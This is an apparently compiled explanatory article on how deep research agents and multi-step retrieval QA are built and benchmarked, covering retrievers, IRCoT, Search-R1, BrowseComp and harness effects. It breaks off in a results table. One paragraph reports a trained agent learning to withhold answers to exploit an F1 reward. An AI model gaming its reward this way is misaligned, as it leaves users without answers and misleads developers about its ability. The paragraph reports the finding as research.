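# Evaluating Deep Research Systems and Multi-Step Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering

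## What a deep research system does and what a test of one contains

A deep research system is a language model that plans, searches many times, reads pages and writes an answer or a cited report. People use them for work that would take hours with a search engine, such as comparing competitors, checking a company before investing in it or reviewing a scientific literature. Researchers use benchmarks, which are sets of questions with a method for marking the answers, to measure how well the systems do this work.

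Google released Deep Research on 11 December 2024. *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini* (Citron, 2024) described a loop in which Google's model searches, finds something of interest and starts a new search based on what it has learned. OpenAI followed on 2 February 2025 with deep research in ChatGPT, which ran on a version of its o3 model. According to *Introducing deep research* (OpenAI, 2025), the company trained that model on hard browsing and reasoning tasks using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. A run took 5 to 30 minutes.

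Users now have more say over the plan and the sources. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, they can edit the research plan, interrupt a run to change its focus, and choose sources from the open web, particular websites, uploaded files and connected apps. OpenAI recommends ordinary search for quick facts. Google offers developers a faster version of its agent and a more thorough one, Deep Research Max. In *Gemini Deep Research agent*, Google estimates that a typical task on the faster version uses about 80 search queries and costs $1 to $3, while a demanding task on Max uses up to about 160 queries and costs $3 to $7. Research time is limited to 60 minutes. Haas and Tadepalli (2026), in *Deep Research Max*, add that the same infrastructure powers research features in the Gemini app, NotebookLM, Google Search and Google Finance, and that customers can turn off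 web access and run the agent on private documents alone.

### One request, from plan to report

Suppose a user asks which of four Chinese electric-car makers earned the most gross profit per vehicle last year. The system first plans its work by splitting the question into smaller ones whose answers combine into the final one, a step known as decomposition. Here, it needs each company's gross profit on cars and the number of cars it sold. Google's *Gemini Deep Research* explains that the model also works out which sub-tasks can run at the same time and which must wait for others. In this example, the system can research the four companies in parallel, but it needs both figures for a company before it can calculate the profit per vehicle.

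Next the model writes a query, perhaps a company's name with the words "annual report gross profit", and sends it to a retriever, the component that returns ranked documents from a collection. The retriever returns a list of titles, addresses and short extracts. The model picks an entry and opens the page.

The model can change its search based on what it reads there. If the annual report gives a single profit figure for cars and batteries together, the model writes a new query to find the note that separates the two, which it had no reason to look for before reading the report. This alternation of search and reasoning, in which each finding shapes the next query, is called interleaved retrieval. A hop is a fact that the system must establish on the way to the answer, and this question requires at least eight hops before any arithmetic.

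According to Google, the model itself determines when it has gathered enough information to stop searching, and the developers had to balance thoroughness against the computation required and how long users would wait. A model that stops too soon may rank three companies and guess where the fourth belongs, while one that keeps searching eventually reaches the limit on time or searches. After the search ends, the model writes the answer and links each figure to its source page, so that the reader can check the inputs and redo the division.

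In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues describe a loop in which an agent repeatedly sends queries to a retriever and receives search results as observations until it arrives at an answer. A search agent is a language model that runs such a loop and decides when to search, what to search for and when to stop. *DR Tulu 2* notes that a single attempt during training often takes hundreds of searches, which return so much text that the system also has to manage its memory. *Deep Research*, a survey by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), lists memory management as one of four components, along with query planning, information acquisition and answer generation. A system that manages memory poorly can find the right figure early in a run and no longer have it available when it writes the report.

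### Where the facts come from

A language model can answer many questions without searching. When it is trained on a huge body of text, facts that recur in the text become partly encoded in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. This knowledge doesn't extend beyond the training text, is patchy for obscure subjects, and comes without a source. It also complicates testing, because a right answer does not prove that the search found it.

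For everything else the system depends on its retriever, and there are two basic designs. Keyword retrieval matches words. Its standard formula, BM25, gives a document *D* the following score for a query *Q* made up of the words *q₁*, *q₂* and so on:

$$\text{score}(D,Q)=\sum_i \text{IDF}(q_i)\cdot\frac{f(q_i,D)\,(k_1+1)}{f(q_i,D)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{L}\right)}$$

Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the document, |*D*| is the document's length, *L* is the average document length in the collection, and *k₁* and *b* are constants, commonly about 1.2 and 0.75. IDF (inverse document frequency) gives rare words more weight. In a common version of IDF, a word that occurs in ten of a million documents has a weight of about 11.5, while a word that occurs in half of them has a weight of about 0.7. The fraction makes each repetition of a word add less to the score than the one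 before. In a document of average length, ten occurrences contribute about twice as much as one. The part with *b* keeps long documents from scoring higher merely because they contain more words.

Dense retrieval matches a query to passages by meaning. A neural network turns each passage into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and is trained so that passages with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings. The retriever embeds the query in the same way and returns the passages with the closest embeddings. A query for "profit on each car" can then find a passage about "vehicle margin", which BM25 would score zero because the two share no words. BM25 often does better when the searcher wants an exact match, such as for a part number or an unusual surname.

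Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) joins a retriever to a language model. Lewis and colleagues named the method in 2020. In the simple early form that *PANINI-DR* (2026) describes, the retriever selects passages relevant to the question and the model uses them to write an answer. In single-pass retrieval, the system searches once, using the user's question as the query. This would work well for the question about car makers only if someone had already published the comparison. Shi and colleagues distinguish standard RAG from deep research by workflow, which is fixed in standard RAG and flexible in deep research. The distinction is less clear in practice than in their table, because a deep research system also writes from retrieved text and so is loosely a form of RAG.

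### The parts of a test

Any test of these systems needs a question, a reference answer or a rubric, a search environment, a harness and a grader. *DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, May 2026) illustrates all five. It has 100 tasks, each about one industry. Each task names eight comparable entities, such as car makers, and eight things to find out about each, so the agent has to fill a table of 64 cells.

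The reference answer for a cell is a value, a range, or a statement that the figure is not available, and testers record its sources. When no single answer can be right, they instead write a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often weighted, and grade the report against it.

The search environment determines what the agent can find. Xie and colleagues gave every model the same three tools, for searching the web, opening pages and reading PDF files, and turned off the host software's built-in search tools. Other testers replace the live web with a fixed set of documents and also choose the retriever.

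The harness, which some papers call a scaffold, is the software around a model that supplies its tools, prompts, memory handling and limits. In this test the limits were 200 tool calls and 30 minutes per task, and any cell still empty at the end scored zero. Eight of the nine models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line program, and the ninth, GPT-5.5, ran in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent.

An LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's output, scored each cell 1, 0.5, 0.25 or 0 under a written rule. On a sample of 200 cells, its agreement with human scores had a kappa of 0.82. Kappa corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1.

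GPT-5.5 came first with 33.37%, and the weakest model scored 16.79%. GPT-5.5 was also the only model run in Codex, and it was the judge. Its lead may well be real, but the design does not show how much of it comes from the model, from Codex, or from a judge that might favour its own phrasing.

### Why a score belongs to the whole combination

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that a leaderboard with one number per model reports scores from one harness, which readers often do not know, and that the ranking can change in a different harness. They also argue that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, the harness often matters more than the model. Most of their evidence comes from programming. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in one harness and 55.4% in another.

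GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant questions that require browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps, provides evidence closer to deep research. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran each of five models in three harnesses. On the middle difficulty level, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher in its best harness than in its worst. That figure excludes runs damaged by a software fault; counting those runs as wrong reduces the gap to 14 points. The gap for GPT-5.5 was 6 points. The simplest harness had a web browser where the other two had a search tool, so the gap does not isolate the effect of how each harness organises the work. Still, the same model scored differently depending on the harness and tools it was combined with, and a reader could not have predicted the gap from the model's name alone.

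Some differences between harnesses' results come from run-to-run variation. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that, on one set of hard tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. A difference between single runs in two harnesses may therefore disappear when the runs are repeated. The choice of harness also matters more on some benchmarks than on others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates how similarly different harnesses rank the same models, with higher values meaning closer agreement. The estimate is 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published computations, and 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, a test of web navigation. The OnlineMind2Web estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

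Someone choosing a product can test the model and harness together, but someone making a claim about the model alone needs to test the same models in several harnesses, as *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends. Testers need to take the same care with the search environment and the grader, since a better retriever or a more lenient grader can raise a score with no change to the model.

### Three kinds of output

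A question with one short answer is the easiest to grade, because the grader only has to compare the system's answer with the reference and mark it right or wrong. BrowseComp, for example, is a set of questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. But this kind of grading gives a lucky guess the same mark as a documented finding.

Other questions ask for a complete set or a table, such as every company that meets some condition, with its revenue and founding date. The agent must find all the members, leave out items that don't qualify and judge when the list is complete. A single right-or-wrong mark would not show which of these the agent got wrong. WideSearch tests this by having an agent fill a table from web sources. DeepWeb-Bench also tests it, and any precise number entered in a cell whose true answer is "not available" scores zero.

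Two good reports on the same question may have almost no sentences in common, so comparing a report with a reference answer would penalise legitimate differences. Testers therefore grade reports with rubrics. They check separately whether the cited pages support the claims, because a fluent, well-organised report can cite pages that do not support them. Shi and colleagues list factual accuracy, verified citations, coherent structure and coverage of key points among the qualities to measure.

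### The general metrics

Most results for short answers and sets use a handful of measures.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of questions with a right answer | 60 right out of 100 gives 60% |
| Precision | Share of the returned items that are correct | 8 correct companies in a list of 10 give 0.8 |
| Recall | Share of the correct items that the system returned | 8 of the 16 companies that qualify give 0.5 |
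| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ 1.3 gives about 0.62 |
| pass@4 | Share of questions with at least one right answer in four attempts | One right attempt out of four counts as 1 |
| avg@4 | Mean accuracy over four attempts | One right attempt out of four counts as 0.25 |

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. If a system returns one of 16 correct companies and nothing else, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.06. The ordinary average of the two is 0.53, but F1 is 0.12. Recall also applies to the search itself. Evidence recall is the share of a question's evidence documents that the agent's searches returned. Evidence documents are those that people or auditors have judged to support some part of the correct answer.

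The gap between pass@4 and avg@4 depends on how a system's successes are spread across the questions. If a system has an avg@4 of 25%, its pass@4 is 25% if it solves the same quarter of the questions on every attempt, and 100% if it solves every question exactly once in four attempts. If each attempt has an independent 25% chance on every question, the expected pass@4 is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. For a user who asks once and can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, avg@4 is the more relevant score.

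OpenAI's launch announcement of February 2025 reported two GAIA scores for its system: 67.36% as pass@1, which uses a single attempt, and 72.57% as cons@64, which takes the most common answer among 64 attempts. By May 2026, Xie and colleagues wrote that current products had largely saturated headline scores on GAIA.

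## Searching once and searching between reasoning steps

*Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues, 2022) explains why single-pass retrieval fails on some questions, using the example "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" A search with the question's own words finds the Wikipedia article on Lost Gravity, a roller coaster. The article does not mention the country, but a reader can infer from it that a company called Mack Rides built the ride. A second search, for Mack Rides, shows that the company is German.

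A page about Mack Rides may not contain the words "Lost Gravity", so BM25 is unlikely to rank it above pages about other manufacturers. A dense retriever may also rank it low, because a question about a roller coaster and a passage about a German company may not be close in meaning. Retrieving more results is unreliable when the page could be anywhere in the ranking. Searching for "Mack Rides" would find the page, but that name appears only in the result of the first search.

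*DetouR* (2026) puts this dependence into notation. At each follow-up step *t*, the agent works out what to look for, turns that into a query and gets back a list of passages:

$$z_t=\gamma(q,s_{t-1}),\qquad q_t=\phi(q,s_{t-1},z_t),\qquad L_t=R_k(q_t)$$

Here *q* is the user's question, *s*ₜ₋₁ is the information the agent has after the previous step, *z*ₜ is the new target, *q*ₜ is the query and *L*ₜ holds the top *k* passages. Single-pass retrieval has no *s*. For Lost Gravity the target is Mack Rides, and the model can't get that name from *q* alone unless the ride's builder is already stored in its parameters.

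Some multi-hop questions don't have this structure. "Who was born first, Jan de Bont or Raoul Walsh?" names both people, so a system can look up the two dates in parallel, as with the four car makers in the previous section. The number of hops is therefore a poor guide to whether a question needs interleaved retrieval, which depends on whether a later query relies on an earlier answer.

### How IRCoT works

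Khot and colleagues called their method IRCoT, for interleaved retrieval guided by chain of thought. A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The procedure is short:

1. Retrieve *K* paragraphs, using the question as the query.
2. Show the model the question, the paragraphs collected so far and its reasoning so far. Keep only the first sentence it writes next.
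3. Stop if that sentence contains "answer is:" or if the model has taken eight steps.
4. Otherwise, use the sentence as the next query, add up to *K* more paragraphs to the collection and go back to step 2. Keep at most 15 paragraphs in total.
5. Give the collected paragraphs to a reader, which is the same model with a fresh prompt, and have it answer the question.

In the roller coaster example, the model first writes that Mack Rides manufactured Lost Gravity. That sentence names the company, which the question did not, so using it as a query can find the company's page. The reader in step 5 starts again from the paragraphs because taking the answer directly from the loop's reasoning usually gave worse results.

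The test used four datasets of multi-hop questions. HotpotQA contains questions that connect Wikipedia passages, usually two, and marks the sentences that support each answer. 2WikiMultihopQA combines Wikipedia text with the structured database Wikidata and records the reasoning path to each answer. A typical question asks when the director of a certain film died. MuSiQue combines two to four single-fact questions into one, such as which castle is in the city where the performer of a certain album was born. IIRC provides a passage with only part of the needed information, and the rest is on the Wikipedia pages of people and things the passage mentions.

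Khot and colleagues used 500 test questions from each dataset and another 100 to tune the settings. The baseline searched once with the question and kept between 5 and 15 paragraphs, whichever number worked best in tuning. Both methods used BM25 and could keep at most 15 paragraphs. The results in the table are from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI has since withdrawn, so they are of historical interest. Answer F1 applies the formula from the previous section to the words in the answer. If the reference is "Casa Loma" and the system answers "Casa Loma castle", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8.

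| Dataset | Paragraphs in the collection | Gain in recall (points) | Answer F1 with one search | Answer F1 with IRCoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 11.3 | 53.6 | 60.7 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 430,000 | 22.6 | 54.8 | 68.0 |
| MuSiQue | 139,000 | 12.5 | 29.4 | 36.5 |
| IIRC | 1.9 million | 21.2 | 49.8 | 49.9 |

Searching between steps also made the written reasoning more accurate. Khot and colleagues checked GPT-3's reasoning by hand on 40 questions from each dataset. Compared with one search, IRCoT halved the number of answers with a factual error on HotpotQA and cut it by 40% on 2WikiMultihopQA. One MuSiQue question asks when the governorship ended in the city where the author of *Sacerdotii Nostri Primordia* died. With one search, the model correctly named Pope John XXIII as the author but made an error at the next hop, writing that he died in Rome, and answered 1870. With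 IRCoT, it wrote that he died in Vatican City and correctly answered 1952.

### Why better retrieval may not improve answers

On IIRC, recall rose by 21.2 points but the answers hardly changed. Khot and colleagues suggest this is probably because GPT-3 had already learned the relevant facts. It scored 52.1 with only the supplied passage, slightly more than with either retrieval method. Flan-T5-XXL, a much smaller model, gained 2.5 points of F1 from a 10.2-point rise in recall, which fits this explanation.

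A model can also be too weak to use the paragraphs it retrieves. Khot and colleagues tested Flan-T5 models of several sizes. Even the smallest, with about 0.2 billion parameters, retrieved more of the right paragraphs with IRCoT than with one search, but it was the only size whose answers did not improve. The 3-billion-parameter model answered better with IRCoT than GPT-3, which is 58 times larger, did with one search.

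Average recall can also rise even if the system never finds all the paragraphs a question needs. If a question needs three paragraphs and a better search finds two of them instead of one, recall doubles from 33% to 67%, but the system still lacks a fact it needs. A tester would have to report both recall and accuracy to show that the search improved but the answers did not.

### Who decides on the next query

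IRCoT searches after every sentence the model writes and uses that sentence as the query, whether or not it makes a good one. *SoK* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that some early systems used even cruder triggers, such as searching after every *n* words or word fragments. Later methods gave the model more control over when to search and what to ask.

| Method | How the next query comes about |
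|---|---|
| IRCoT | The procedure takes the model's latest sentence of reasoning |
| Self-Ask | The model writes a sub-question, and the software sends it to Google Search |
| DecomP | A prompt splits the task and assigns each part to a suitable component, with BM25 handling retrieval |
| ReAct | The model alternates reasoning with actions, and an action can be a request for a Wikipedia page by title |
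| Search-R1 | The model decides when to search and writes the query, after training that rewards right answers |

Self-Ask and DecomP both rely on decomposition, so they do best when questions split in predictable ways. A later version of DecomP beat IRCoT by 2.8 F1 points on 2WikiMultihopQA, and Khot and colleagues suspect this is because the dataset has only a few easily predicted patterns. ReAct is closer to today's search agents, since the model chooses its next action after seeing the result of the last one. The published scores can't be used to tell which method is best, because the tests used different language models, search tools and samples of questions.

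All of these methods except Search-R1 depend on prompting, and a prompted model may search badly. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on seven datasets with Qwen2.5-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, and measured exact match, the share of answers that match the reference word for word. Single-pass retrieval averaged 30.4%, while prompted IRCoT averaged 23.9%. IRCoT did worse than single-pass retrieval on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, where it had helped GPT-3, and slightly better on MuSiQue. The new test used a dense retriever instead of BM25 and returned three passages per search, which may account for some of the reversal. Model size alone is unlikely to explain it, because IRCoT had earlier improved results with a 3-billion-parameter model.

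Search-R1 uses reinforcement learning to teach the model to search. The model reasons in text and, when it wants information, writes a query between two markers. The software runs the query and inserts the three top passages, and the model carries on until it answers or runs out of allowed actions. The training objective is:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

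In this formula, *x* is the question, *y* is the whole run including the retrieved text, and *π* is the model in training. The reward *r* is 1 if the final answer matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. The second term penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point, *π*ref. The reward does not measure the quality of queries, so the model learns to write good ones only because they lead to right answers. Jin and colleagues also excluded the retrieved passages from the training signal, since the model had not written them. This raised the average score from 34.3% to 43.1%.

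The gap between Search-R1's 43.1% and the 30.4% of single-pass retrieval overstates what repeated searching contributes, because Search-R1 was trained on questions from HotpotQA and the mostly single-hop Natural Questions, and the single-pass system was not. The same model trained to reason on those questions without search reached 27.6%, so search clearly helps a trained model. But Jin and colleagues did not train a model to search exactly once, and that comparison is needed to isolate the value of later searches.

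*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Search-R1++, a successor to Search-R1 that raised the average score from 40.3% to 44.2% with the same base model. The 40.3% comes from the paper's rerun of Search-R1, so the improvement over the originally published 43.1% is only about one point. One of the changes was to stop requiring the model to write out its reasoning before each search. That raised the average to 42.2%, although scores on 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue fell slightly. This suggests that, for a trained agent, making the query depend on earlier results may matter more than writing an explanation between searches.

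When Xu and colleagues used F1 as the reward, the model learned to give no answer, because a missing answer and a wrong one both scored zero. They fixed this by subtracting 0.1 from the reward when a run contained no search and another 0.1 when it contained no answer.

They also found that with PPO, the training algorithm Jin and colleagues had used, the agent searched about twice on every kind of question. With an older algorithm, REINFORCE, it averaged 1.02 searches on single-hop questions and 1.68 on multi-hop ones, with about the same accuracy. So an agent can learn to search only once when that is enough, depending on how its developers train it.

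Two searches are far too few for harder benchmarks. *Harness-1* (2026) describes a more recent agent, also trained by reinforcement learning, that can take up to 40 turns and send up to five different queries in each. It can also match exact patterns in the text, reopen documents and check a claim against them. It keeps a list of up to 30 chosen documents and is instructed to use names that link documents as leads for the next search.

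### One query against many on BrowseComp-Plus

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) lets testers compare one search with many at a similar number of documents. It pairs 830 difficult questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Each question has 6.1 evidence documents on average, so testers can calculate evidence recall for both a single query and an agent's whole run.

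Chen and colleagues gave the retriever the complete question as a single query. The top 100 results contained 47.7% of the evidence documents with a dense retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and 4.7% with BM25. The top 1,000 contained 76.7% and 13.7%, respectively. Agents could search repeatedly and received five results per search. GPT-5 found 79.0% of the evidence with the dense retriever, averaging 21.7 searches (about 109 results), and 61.7% with BM25, averaging 23.2 searches (about 116 results).

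This is strong evidence that an agent's queries find documents that the original question misses. An agent's later searches often return documents it has already seen, so GPT-5 got fewer than 109 distinct documents. Its advantage would be larger if both sides had retrieved the same number of distinct documents.

Some of GPT-5's success may come from its own knowledge rather than from learning from earlier results. It answered 26.2% of the questions correctly with no search tool, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it may have seen BrowseComp questions in training. A model that suspects the answer can search for it and find the supporting page at once. Most of the other models could answer very few questions from memory, so this affects their figures less. In the table, the number of results is the average number of searches multiplied by five.

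| Searcher | Closed-book accuracy | Results, dense | Evidence recall, dense | Results, BM25 | Evidence recall, BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One query, the full question | – | 100 | 47.7% | 100 | 4.7% |
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 109 | 79.0% | 116 | 61.7% |
| o3 | 19.5% | 120 | 73.2% | 130 | 56.6% |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 3.1% | 92 | 52.6% | 97 | 35.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4% | 51 | 50.8% | 56 | 23.0% |
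| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7% | 45 | 47.3% | 50 | 21.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 43 | 36.9% | 52 | 16.4% |

With BM25, every agent, including those that could answer almost no questions from memory, found several times as much evidence as the single query. The advantage was less uniform with the dense retriever. The recall of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B was only about five points higher than the single query's for a similar number of results. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 matched the single query with about half as many results. The data don't show whether repeated searching helped GPT-4.1, because the single query's recall at 43 results is known only to be between 14.5%, its recall at five results, and 47.7%. Memory, better searching or both may explain the lead of GPT-5 and o3.

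The comparison also can't separate the effect of interleaving search with reasoning from the effect of decomposing the question. A BrowseComp question contains many clues, and searching for one at a time may work better than searching for all of them at once, even if the agent ignores the results. To test this, someone could have a model write 20 queries in advance, run them all, and compare their combined recall with that of an agent that writes each query after seeing the previous results.

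More recent models score much higher on the benchmark. In 2025, with the dense retriever, Sonnet 4 answered 36.8% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 70.1%. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report 69.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same retriever in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*. When the model instead searched the raw files with command-line tools, which can find an exact phrase or combine several conditions, its score rose to 80.0% and the estimated cost fell from $1,440 to $1,016. Li and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to what the agent did inside the documents it found, such as checking details and picking up leads, and less to finding more of the right documents.

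### Direct comparisons from 2026

Several studies from 2026 compare a single search with repeated searching more directly, and how much repetition helps depends heavily on how good the single search is. *Dissecting Agentic RAG* (Shaikh, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 HotpotQA questions. Exact match was 43.1% with one dense search and 53.2% with a full pipeline that searches several times. The pipeline splits the question into sub-questions at the start, searches for each in turn, and calls the model again only to write the answer. No query can use a name found by an earlier search, so this is decomposition with several searches rather than interleaved retrieval.

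Shaikh credits most of the gain to the search loop, because stopping after one sub-question cut the score to 46.1%. But that version never searched for the rest of the question. A fairer comparison is the test in which the system searched once with the whole question, then reordered the results with a reranker, a second model that scores each candidate passage against the query. This version scored 51.9%. On that evidence, a better single search accounts for 8.8 of the 10.1 points gained, and the additional searches account for the other 1.3.

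Limiting an agent to one search can likewise make single-pass retrieval look worse than it is. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) reports that *Search-R1* scored 9.8% on HotpotQA when limited to one search, 32.4% with two and 34.6% with six, after which more searches made no difference. The jump from one search to two fits a dataset of mostly two-hop questions. But 9.8% is suspiciously low, given that the ordinary single-pass system in Jin and colleagues' tests scored 29.9% on HotpotQA. An agent trained to search repeatedly probably performs badly when limited to one search.

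The largest gap comes from *AgenticRAG* (2026), which tested retrieval on BRIGHT, a benchmark where finding the right document takes reasoning. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the right document ranked first 8.41% of the time after a single search and 49.6% of the time with an agent. Some of that gain may come from the agent reading several candidates before it ranks them, which a reranker could also do.

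*Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) compares an agent with a fixed single-pass pipeline strengthened with components such as a reranker. Neither was consistently better. The agent retrieved more relevant material because it rewrote queries well, while the pipeline was better at choosing the most useful documents from what it had retrieved. The study concludes that a well-tuned pipeline can match or beat the agent at lower cost.

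*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026) tested whether interleaving helps even when retrieval is perfect, using 11 models and 1,186 chemistry questions with one to four hops. The models averaged 69.1% accuracy when given all the passages they needed, and 80.9% when they could search up to five times and wrote a tentative answer after each search. This suggests that receiving the evidence in stages helps a model combine it.

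Much of the difference came from reasoning time. GPT-4o scored 56.3% with the passages supplied and 82.0% with repeated searching, but prompting it to reason step by step over the supplied passages raised the first score to 78.1%, leaving a gap of about four points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, had a gap of three points, even though it wrote more text over the supplied passages than in the search loop. Astaraki and colleagues did not include an ordinary single search, so the study does not measure how much interleaving improves on one.

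None of these tests shows whether running many searches at once could replace running several in sequence. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) offers some evidence from a different setting, in which an agent searches a record of long conversations. Recall on multi-hop questions rose by more than 30% over successive steps, and running more searches in parallel did not make up for taking fewer steps. The Lost Gravity example gives a reason to expect the same on the web, because no number of parallel searches would help if none of them could include the name Mack Rides.

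### What repeated searching costs

Each search adds a chance of error. If an agent gets each hop right 90% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it completes a four-hop chain about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). An early mistake also misdirects later queries. An agent that names the wrong manufacturer for Lost Gravity will find an accurate page about that company, then report the wrong country and cite the page as its source. Later evidence can expose the error, but only if the agent checks it against the original question.

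Astaraki and colleagues define several of these failures precisely enough to count them in a log:

- An agent drifts when its partial answer contains a key name or formula and its next query includes none of them.
- It latches on to a distractor when it keeps pursuing a similar but wrong term, such as "benzylic" where the question concerns "phenoxyl".
- It stops too early if it finishes with insufficient evidence and less than 80% of the hops covered, and too late if it keeps searching with sufficient evidence in hand.
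- It fails at composition when the right fact is among the retrieved passages and the final answer still gets it wrong.

Such failures help explain why repeated searching can make a model miss some questions even as it helps with others. Mistral Large answered 13.8% of the chemistry questions correctly only when it searched repeatedly, but it also missed about 11% that it had answered correctly from the supplied passages, so its net gain was 2.7 points.

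Interleaved searches are slow because each has to wait for the model to read the previous results, so the delay grows with the number of steps. Even Shaikh's pipeline, which does not consult the model between searches, took 5.6 seconds per question, compared with 0.5 seconds for one dense search and 2.5 seconds for a single search with a reranker. Most of the pipeline's time went on splitting the question and writing the answer.

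The amount of text also grows, which raises the cost because providers charge by the token, a word or part of a word. *AgenticRAG* used 52,300 tokens per query on BRIGHT, 2.6 times as many as a single search. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about long financial filings, it used 114,800, which was 7.8 times as many. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* reports that an agent's extra cost is up to 3.6 times the cost of the fixed pipeline.

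In a long run, a model can process more tokens rereading earlier search results than reading new ones. On BrowseComp-Plus, each search returns five extracts of up to 512 tokens, so 22 searches return up to about 56,000 tokens. If the software sends the whole history back to the model after every search, the model processes the first batch 22 times, the second 21 times and so on, for a total of up to about 648,000 tokens. Providers often charge less for recently processed text, and developers can also trim the history. In Astaraki and colleagues' system, the model sees all ten passages from the latest search but at most two from each earlier one, so it never sees more than about 18 at once.

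## Short-answer questions whose answers are hard to find

OpenAI published BrowseComp in April 2025 to test whether agents can find obscure facts on the open web. Each of its 1,266 questions has a short answer, such as a name or a title. *LoHoSearch* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) describes such benchmarks as the de facto standard for measuring search agents.

### Writing a question backwards

BrowseComp's writers started with the answer to each question. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) explains that a writer chose a person, place or thing, collected properties that only it has in combination, and asked for whatever has all of them. One question asks for a short-lived 1990s television series with one actor who was born in Tennessee, another who was an immigrant from the Caribbean, and a third whose father spent more than three decades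 in law enforcement. Many series fit any one of these clues.

An invented question shows how the clues work together:

*Which novel from the 1980s, first published in a Nordic language, was its author's only novel? The author trained as a pharmacist, the story takes place on an island that has since lost its ferry service, and the English translator once played chess for their country.*

Suppose Nordic publishers published 12,000 novels in that decade. If the clues are independent, multiplying 12,000 by the share of novels that fit each clue gives the expected number of other novels that fit every clue. The shares in the table are made up.

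| Clue | Share of novels that fit | Rivals expected to fit every clue so far |
|---|---|---|
| Nordic novel from the 1980s | – | 12,000 |
| The author's only novel | 1 in 3 | 4,000 |
| Author trained as a pharmacist | 1 in 250 | 16 |
| Set on an island that lost its ferry | 1 in 20 | 0.8 |
| Translator played chess for their country | 1 in 50 | 0.016 |

The intended novel fits every clue because the writer took the clues from it. After four clues, the chance that at least one other novel also fits is about 55% (1 − e^−0.8). The fifth clue cuts that chance to under 2%. The writer of a real question doesn't know these shares, so they have to judge whether the clues are enough.

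An agent can't get a list of novels by pharmacists from a search engine. A good first step is to find the clue that gives the shortest list of candidates. Here that is probably the chess clue, because chess federations publish their teams. The agent would look for players who became translators, find the novels they translated, and check the authors. Someone who already has the title only needs to confirm five facts, perhaps on four or five pages.

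### Checks on difficulty, and the first results

Writers had to show that a question was hard before it entered the benchmark. According to *LakeQA* (2026), they tried up to five simple search-engine queries to make sure that none revealed the answer. They also confirmed that leading models of the time, including an early version of OpenAI's deep research system, could not answer the question. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, the writer added criteria to make the question harder.

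Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), who introduced the benchmark in *BrowseComp*, also had the question writers attempt each other's questions without help from AI. They answered 367 of 1,255, with 317 answers matching the reference, and gave up on the rest after two hours. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) repeated the exercise with different people, who had to search for at least two hours before giving up, and they solved 30%. These figures describe good general searchers with a few hours to work, and a specialist would presumably do better on questions in their field, such as a film historian on questions about films.

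In the original paper, GPT-4o scored 0.6% without browsing and 1.9% with it. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 9.9% without browsing, so reasoning over remembered facts helped more than giving a weaker model a browser. Deep Research scored 51.5%, but Wei and colleagues disclosed that OpenAI had trained it on data designed for this type of task, so its lead is partly due to that training.

Other systems of the period did much worse. Allabadi and colleagues tested an open-source agent and one system each from Anthropic and Google on 60 BrowseComp questions, and all three got every question wrong. Their improved version of the open-source agent, which splits each question into parts and searches for each part, answered six correctly.

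### From half to more than 90%

Zhao and colleagues report that the major model families' scores rose from 30% in August 2025 to over 90% by May 2026. The table's scores for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), and those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos 5 come from a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from the laboratories' documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the September scores.

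| Reported | System | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI Deep Research | 51.5% | – |
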